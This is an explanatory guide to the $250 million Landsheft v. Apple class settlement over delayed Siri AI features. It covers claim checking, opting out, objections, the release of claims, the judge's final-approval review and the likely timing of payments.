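The softer wording may reassure honest buyers who don't remember exactly what they expected two years ago. It also makes lying less risky, although a false claim can still be fraud. Verita may audit claims, according to the form. Apple gives up its own legal claims against the named plaintiffs and their lawyers over the lawsuit, except for those involving false or fraudulent requests for payment.

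### How Verita checks claims

Verita makes the initial decision on whether a claim is valid and can use Apple's records to check it. A serial number shows whether the phone is an eligible model and whether someone has already claimed for it. It does not prove who bought the phone, since anyone holding a second-hand iPhone can look up its number. Apple's records may identify the buyers of phones it sold directly, but they may be less complete for phones sold by carriers and other stores.

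The agreement requires "robust fraud prevention protocols" but does not describe them or name Covalynt, the company that screens claims for fraud. Some secrecy is sensible, because people who knew the tests could tailor false claims to pass them. But it also means buyers cannot tell how likely the screening is to reject an honest claim.

Verita reports its decisions at the end of December, and the lawyers for both sides then have ten days to discuss any they disagree with. They may not withhold approval of a claim without "good cause". If they cannot agree, they must present the disputed claim to Judge Wise with the papers for final approval.

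The claimant has no formal role in this process. Verita must tell the lawyers why it rejected a claim, but the agreement does not expressly require it to tell the claimant, and there is no separate appeal. The agreement also bars lawsuits against Verita over decisions that substantially followed its terms. A claimant who learns of a rejection should contact Verita and the buyers' lawyers quickly, since the lawyers' discussions are due to end around 10 January 2027.

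Apple has little financial reason to fight individual claims. The buyers' lawyers are in a more awkward position because they represent both the person whose claim is in dispute and the other claimants, whose payments may shrink if Verita approves the claim.

### How to opt out

To opt out, a buyer sends Verita, the settlement administrator, a signed request that clearly asks to leave the settlement. The request can go by post to P.O. Box 301132, Los Angeles, CA 90030-1132, or by email to the address on the settlement website. The agreement allowed only post, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California added email in its July order.

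The request must include the buyer's name and address and the case name and number, *Landsheft v. Apple Inc.*, No. 5:25-cv-02668. The court's order also requires an email address, while the official notice requires a telephone number. Including both is safest.

A buyer who wants to opt out must do so individually, although a representative can do it for a child or a company. The agreement and the order both forbid group requests, so a law firm can't remove thousands of clients with one letter. This makes it harder to assemble a large separate case against Apple.

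For most buyers, opting out makes little financial sense. A lawsuit would cost much more than the average estimated overpayment of $61.06, and claimants may get that much from the settlement anyway. Opting out could suit someone who wants a full refund or who believes their state's law allows much higher damages. That person would have to prove the case from the beginning, at their own expense, against a company that has now delivered the missing features. Clarkson Law Firm also warns on its page about the case that the law limits how long people have to file.

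### How to object

An objection is for someone who wants to stay in the class but thinks the judge should reject the settlement or reduce the lawyers' fees or the awards to the named plaintiffs. It goes to the federal court in San Jose, not to Verita. The objector can post it, deliver it in person or file it through the court's electronic system. It must contain:

- the objector's full name, contact details and signature, and the contact details of any lawyer representing them
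- the case name and number
- information showing that the objector is in the class
- detailed reasons for objecting, with any supporting evidence
- whether the objection concerns only the objector, part of the class or all of it
- a list of every case in which the objector or their lawyer has objected to a settlement in the past five years

The list of past objections can help the judge spot lawyers who routinely object to settlements hoping someone will pay them to stop. Small mistakes should not disqualify an objection, because the order allows one that "substantially complies" with the requirements.

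The objection deadline is slightly unclear. One sentence of the order accepts objections postmarked "by" the deadline, but another requires them to be filed or postmarked "prior to" it. The agreement gives anyone filing electronically until 5 p.m. Pacific Time on the last day. Sending the objection before 21 December avoids the problem.

A buyer who objects to the settlement as a whole is asking the judge to reject it, because the judge cannot order better terms. If the objection succeeds, nobody gets paid and the lawsuit continues. The notice states, "If that is what you want to happen, you must object." A buyer can also object only to the lawyers' fee, which the judge can reduce while still approving the settlement.

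Objectors don't have to attend the hearing. Those who want to speak must say so in the objection, and a lawyer speaking for them must notify the court by 10 February 2027. Apple and the buyers' lawyers have until 17 February to reply to objections. Class members who do not file a valid objection lose the right to challenge the settlement later, including on appeal.

The agreement bars Apple, the named plaintiffs and their lawyers from encouraging objections. As written, the ban also covers Pomerantz LLP, but it is unclear how far it restricts the firm, whose five clients opposed preliminary approval and did not sign the agreement.

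### What class members give up

The release is the part of the settlement in which class members give up their legal claims. It takes effect only when the settlement becomes final, and it then applies equally to those who claimed, objected or did nothing.

Class members can no longer sue Apple over an eligible iPhone based on the facts behind this lawsuit, whether they allege fraud, false advertising or breach of contract. They give up claims for both compensation and punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. The release also protects Apple's directors, employees, contractors and insurers, among others. It binds class members' spouses and heirs too, so a husband could not bring the claim that his wife gave up.

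The release covers only events before the settlement becomes final, so it would not protect Apple if the company misled the same buyers about a different feature in 2028. It is also limited to claims about the seven eligible iPhone models, so someone who bought an iPhone 16 and an iPad because of the same Siri advertising would probably keep any claim over the iPad.

Class members also release "unknown claims", meaning claims within the scope of the release that they do not yet know they have. The release remains in force even if they later discover new facts. Suppose internal messages emerged in 2028 showing that Apple's executives knew in June 2024 that the new Siri could not be ready in time. A class member who had settled for $61 still could not sue again over the same advertising.

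Section 1542 of California's Civil Code normally prevents a general release like this one from covering claims that a person did not know of or suspect when signing, if knowing about them would have materially affected the decision to settle. The agreement waives this protection and similar rules in other states. Even with the waiver, the release does not cover unrelated matters, such as a hidden defect in the phone's battery.

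The waiver protects Apple because, without it, people who had taken the money could return to court whenever a new document appeared. But it also applies to millions of people who never signed anything, and the official notices do not mention section 1542 or unknown claims. The long notice briefly summarizes the release and refers readers to the agreement for the rest.

The release leaves some claims alone:

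- claims for bodily or personal injury
- claims for property damage
- product liability claims, which concern harm caused by a defective product
- claims to enforce the settlement itself
- two lawsuits by Apple shareholders

A buyer whose iPhone 16 overheated and burned a table could therefore take the Siri payment and still sue over the table.

### The two shareholder cases

Both shareholder lawsuits date from 2025, and their case numbers show that the court assigned them to Judge Wise too.

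*City of Coral Springs Police Officers Pension Plan v. Apple Inc.* is an investor lawsuit. In such cases, people who bought shares typically argue that a company's misleading statements inflated the share price and that they lost money when the truth came out. In May 2026 the settlement agreement treated the case as a separate matter, and its status since then is unclear.

*In re Apple Inc. AI Derivative Litigation* is a derivative lawsuit, in which shareholders sue on behalf of the company, usually against its directors and executives. Any damages normally go to the company, not to the shareholders who sued. The status of the case since May 2026 is unclear.

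Under an exception in the release, an Apple shareholder can accept a payment for an iPhone without losing any rights in the two named cases. Without the exception, Apple could have argued that an iPhone buyer had also given up a shareholder claim over the delay, because the release covers "derivative" claims and protects Apple's directors and officers.

### Apple's right to cancel

Apple can cancel the settlement if too many buyers opt out. The two sides agreed on the number that would allow this and gave it to Judge Wise confidentially.

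This protects Apple because its $250 million payment does not shrink when buyers opt out. If 100,000 did, Apple could also face 100,000 lawsuits. Keeping the number secret makes it harder for a lawyer to collect just enough opt-outs to threaten the deal and then demand money to withdraw them. The ban on group requests also makes the limit harder to reach.

Verita must report the number of valid opt-outs by 28 December 2026. If the number exceeds the limit, Apple may cancel the settlement in writing by 10 January 2027. If it does, the lawsuit will resume and claims already filed will bring no payment. Otherwise, Apple must go ahead with the settlement.

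## What must the court still decide, and when could payments arrive?

Judge Noël Wise must still decide whether to give the settlement final approval and how much to award the buyers' lawyers. If she approves the deal at the hearing on 24 February 2027 and nobody appeals, payments to claimants are due by about 26 May. An appeal could delay them by a year or more, even if it challenged only the lawyers' fee.

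### What the judge decided in July

Judge Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held a hearing on 8 July 2026 and granted preliminary approval nine days later, which allowed Verita to start notifying buyers. She also conditionally certified the class, for the settlement only. She found that the buyers' claims had enough in common to settle together, but she did not have to consider whether a court could manage a trial of those claims, as she would before certifying a class for trial.

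The judge made no finding on whether Apple misled anyone. The order also forbids using the settlement as evidence of wrongdoing in other cases, so a buyer who opts out and sues Apple cannot cite the $250 million as proof.

The order grants only preliminary approval, but it is easy to mistake for the final decision because its opening paragraph calls the settlement "fair, adequate, and reasonable". A later paragraph makes that finding subject to further consideration at the final hearing. The headline of MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) omitted "preliminary", though the article included it.

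Some earlier reports misstated the stage the case had reached. On 5 May the parties had only filed their agreement and asked for preliminary approval. The 45-day period for email notices ran from the judge's order, which came in July. IBTimes UK's *Apple's $250M Siri AI Settlement* counted it from 5 May and called the hearing planned for 17 June the final one. iClarified (2026), in an article that seems to predate the July hearing, wrote that the court had granted preliminary approval "today".

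### Why the dates moved

Claims opened on 21 September, three weeks after the court's original deadline for starting the notices. The reason for the delay is unclear; MacRumors reported the proposed change but didn't explain it.

The July order required the parties to propose a matching extension of the deadlines if notices went out late, so the delay took no time away from buyers. Without the extension, claims would have closed on 29 November. The delay did not affect the final hearing on 24 February either, because that date is 65 days after the deadline for objections and the minimum is 60.

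The court has moved the hearing to 24 February 2027, about seven months earlier than the 29 September date in the July order. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reported on 17 August that the judge had set the new date in a court document the week before, and PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* confirms the change. In December, Lake still gave the February date.

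The judge can postpone the hearing without sending class members another notice. Anyone planning to attend should therefore check the settlement website beforehand.

### What the judge weighs at final approval

Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure tells the judge what to consider before finding a settlement fair, reasonable and adequate:

- whether the named plaintiffs and their lawyers represented the class adequately
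- whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, meaning as real opponents
- whether the class gets enough, given the risks of continuing, the method of paying people, the lawyers' fee and any side agreements
- whether the settlement treats class members equitably relative to each other

In July, Judge Wise made preliminary findings in the settlement's favor on the first two. She cannot simply rely on those findings in February, because the parties settled before she certified a class. The Ninth Circuit requires closer scrutiny of such settlements, and it enforced that requirement in *Apple Device Performance*, the case over slowed iPhones.

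Judge Edward Davila, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, first approved that settlement in 2021. The Ninth Circuit set his approval aside in 2022 because he had presumed that a deal negotiated at arm's length was fair. He approved the settlement again in 2023, in the *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. The terms stayed the same, but the mistake delayed the settlement by many months, so Judge Wise has good reason to explain her own decision in detail.

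The evidence that the two sides really bargained is fairly strong. They needed three days with a mediator, and the buyers' lawyers examined thousands of Apple's documents before signing. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Bluetooth Headset* that a mediator's involvement is not enough by itself, so the judge must also look for the three warning signs of collusion.

Two of these are absent, because no money returns to Apple if the settlement becomes final and Apple has not agreed to stay silent about the lawyers' fee. The third, a disproportionate share of the money for the lawyers, depends on how much she awards them and how many buyers claim. If claimants use up the whole net fund, a $70 million fee would be about 29% of the money going to lawyers and claimants together. At the low claim rate in *Lopez v. Apple*, it would be about 44%, because the $95 cap would leave much of the fund unspent.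 That leftover money could still benefit class members, so the 44% figure may make the deal look worse than it turns out to be.

#### Is the relief adequate?

The judge must compare the $250 million with what buyers might have won, allowing for the chance that they would have won nothing. The release of Siri AI in September probably helped the case for approval, because it made going back to court riskier for buyers.

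The method of payment is easier to criticize. If the lawyers' forecast is right, valid claims will cover no more than about one eligible phone in 13, yet the release will bind every class member who has not opted out. An objector could argue that Apple knows who most of the buyers are and should pay them automatically. But splitting the net fund among all eligible phones would pay only $4.69 per phone, before the cost of sending the money. A claims process pays a worthwhile sum, but only to people who file claims. Courts often accept that trade-off when individual losses are small.

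The rule also requires the parties to disclose side agreements. The one known here sets the secret number of opt-outs that would let Apple cancel the settlement. Judge Wise has that number, so she can check whether Apple could cancel too easily.

#### Does it treat buyers equitably?

Every claimant gets the same amount per phone. In July the judge rejected the argument that some buyers' claims were worth more, but class members can raise it again in their objections. The named plaintiffs may also receive up to $2,000 each, and the judge must decide whether their work justifies the extra money.

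#### How have others reacted?

Courts in the Ninth Circuit also consider how class members respond to a settlement. By February the judge will know how many filed claims, objected or opted out. A low number of objections, which lawyers often present as a sign of approval, is weak evidence when most people stand to lose a few dozen dollars and may never have opened the email.

Government officials can also comment on the settlement. The Class Action Fairness Act required Apple to notify federal and state officials of it, and the agreement required Apple to pay for the notice. The court cannot give final approval until 90 days after the officials receive the notice. Apple had to send it within ten days of the May filing, so the waiting period should have ended in August 2026.

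Courts approve most class settlements that reach a final hearing, and nothing in the July order suggests that Judge Wise has serious doubts about this one. She is more likely to change the fee, which she will consider separately, than to reject the deal. She may also have to rule on disputed claims and, if payments reach the cap, decide what happens to any leftover money.

### The earliest likely payment

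Claimants must wait for payment until the settlement's effective date, which comes only after the judge has given final approval and entered judgment, and all time for appeal has run out. The judgment permanently dismisses the class members' claims. Anyone entitled to appeal normally has 30 days from the day the court enters it.

The dates below assume that Judge Wise approves the settlement, enters judgment and decides the fee on the day of the hearing, and that nobody appeals. They follow from the July order and the agreement published by Clarkson Law Firm:

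| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | The buyers' lawyers must file their motion for final approval |
| 24 February | Hearing, approval, judgment and fee award |
| 26 March | Time to appeal ends, and Apple must have paid the lawyers' award into the fund |
| 27 March | Effective date |
| 30 March | Latest date for Verita to pay the lawyers |
| 26 April | Apple must have paid in the rest of the $250 million |
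| 26 May | Payments to claimants and named plaintiffs are due |
| 23 September | Checks issued on 26 May expire |

26 May is the target for finishing payments, so some claimants could be paid earlier if Apple pays promptly and Verita is ready. Payments could also come later, because the agreement allows them "as soon as practicable" after the 60 days if Verita cannot meet the deadline.

Judge Wise may also take time to write her decision. She granted preliminary approval nine days after the July hearing. If she took nine days again, payments would be due in early June. A longer wait would push back every later date by about the same amount.

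Claimants who choose a check have 120 days to cash it and another 30 to request a replacement. For a check issued on 26 May, the deadline to request a replacement would be 23 October. Verita is supposed to contact people who have not cashed their checks after 60 days, if the cost is reasonable. Claimants who move before they are paid should give Verita their new address, since the check may arrive five months or more after the claim deadline.

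### How an appeal would delay payment

A class member who has filed a valid objection can appeal to the Ninth Circuit if Judge Wise approves the settlement. An appeal would delay payment until it is over and the time for any further appeal has passed, including a request to the US Supreme Court. Losing parties usually have 90 days to make that request.

Suppose an objector appeals in March 2027 and the Ninth Circuit upholds the settlement a year later. Even if the objector does not appeal again, the extra 90 days would move the effective date to late June 2028, and payments would be due in late August, 15 months later than in the best case.

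The case over slowed iPhones took longer. Judge Davila first approved the settlement in March 2021, but it did not take effect until 5 November 2023, after the Ninth Circuit had dismissed the last appeal. A similar delay is possible here but not necessarily likely, because the court had to approve the earlier settlement twice.

An appeal over the lawyers' fee alone would also delay payments to claimants. Under the agreement, a fee dispute does not undo the settlement's approval, but it postpones the effective date until the courts resolve the dispute. The same applies to a dispute over the named plaintiffs' awards, which total at most $130,000. If Judge Wise approved the settlement in February but did not decide the fee until June, claimants would have to wait for that decision too.

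Apple and the buyers' lawyers can avoid this delay by agreeing in writing to treat the settlement as effective while an appeal is pending, although neither side has to. This would make the most sense if the appeal sought only to lower the lawyers' fee. Verita could pay claimants as if the lawyers will keep their full award, then distribute the difference later if the fee is reduced. Early payment would be much riskier if the appeal challenged the whole settlement, because Verita could not easily recover money from millions of people if the approval were overturned.

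### The lawyers can be paid first

Apple must pay the lawyers' award into the fund within 30 days of the fee order, and Verita must pass it on to them within two business days. These deadlines apply even if someone appeals, unless the court orders otherwise.

If Judge Wise awarded the maximum $70 million at the hearing and held back 10%, the lawyers could receive $63 million plus expenses by 30 March 2027. An appeal could delay claimants' payments until 2028 or later. Even without an appeal, the lawyers could be paid eight weeks before claimants' payments are due.

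The lawyers must first sign a promise to repay some or all of the money if a court later reduces the award. This protects the fund as long as the firms can still repay it, and the amount held back adds a little more protection.

There is a reasonable case for paying lawyers early. If they had to wait for every appeal to end, an objector with a weak case could offer to drop it for a payment, and the lawyers might agree so they could collect their fee sooner. Early payment removes much of that pressure, but it also means that delay hurts the lawyers less than the people they represent. Since 2018, Rule 23 has also required court approval for any payment to an objector who drops an objection or appeal, which makes such deals less of a threat. The rule tells judges to consider when lawyers get paid, and Judge Wise could require them to wait until class members are paid.

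### Who holds the money in the meantime?

Apple pays the $250 million in three parts. The first, $5,444,056 for notices and administration, was due by 16 August 2026. The second covers whatever the judge awards the lawyers. The third is the rest, about $174 million if the lawyers receive the maximum fee and expenses.

If no one appeals, Apple must make the third payment within 30 days after the effective date. If someone appeals, Apple must pay within a year of the final approval order, even if the appeal is still pending. If the court grants final approval on 24 February 2027, the payment would be due by 24 February 2028 at the latest.

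Apple keeps any return on the settlement money until it pays that money in, after which the interest goes to the class. A year's delay in paying $174 million would cost the class about $1.7 million for each percentage point of annual interest. That is less than a dollar per phone at the claim levels the lawyers expect, so most claimants would mind the delay more than the lost interest.

### What happens if the judge refuses approval

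The settlement would not end immediately if the judge refused to approve it. Apple and the buyers' lawyers would first have to discuss her concerns in good faith and look for changes that might satisfy her. They could, for example, change how they divide the money and ask for approval again. Neither side would have to agree to changes it found unacceptable.

If those efforts failed, the agreement would become void, and Apple would get the unspent money back within 30 days. Claims already filed would bring no payment, but buyers would keep their right to sue.

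If the settlement fails, the lawsuit would resume with Apple's motion to dismiss still undecided. The class would no longer be certified, and neither side could use the failed deal as evidence. Buyers of the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max would probably be dropped from the class, because the lawyers added them solely for the settlement. Those buyers could be left out of the case unless the lawyers got permission to add them again.
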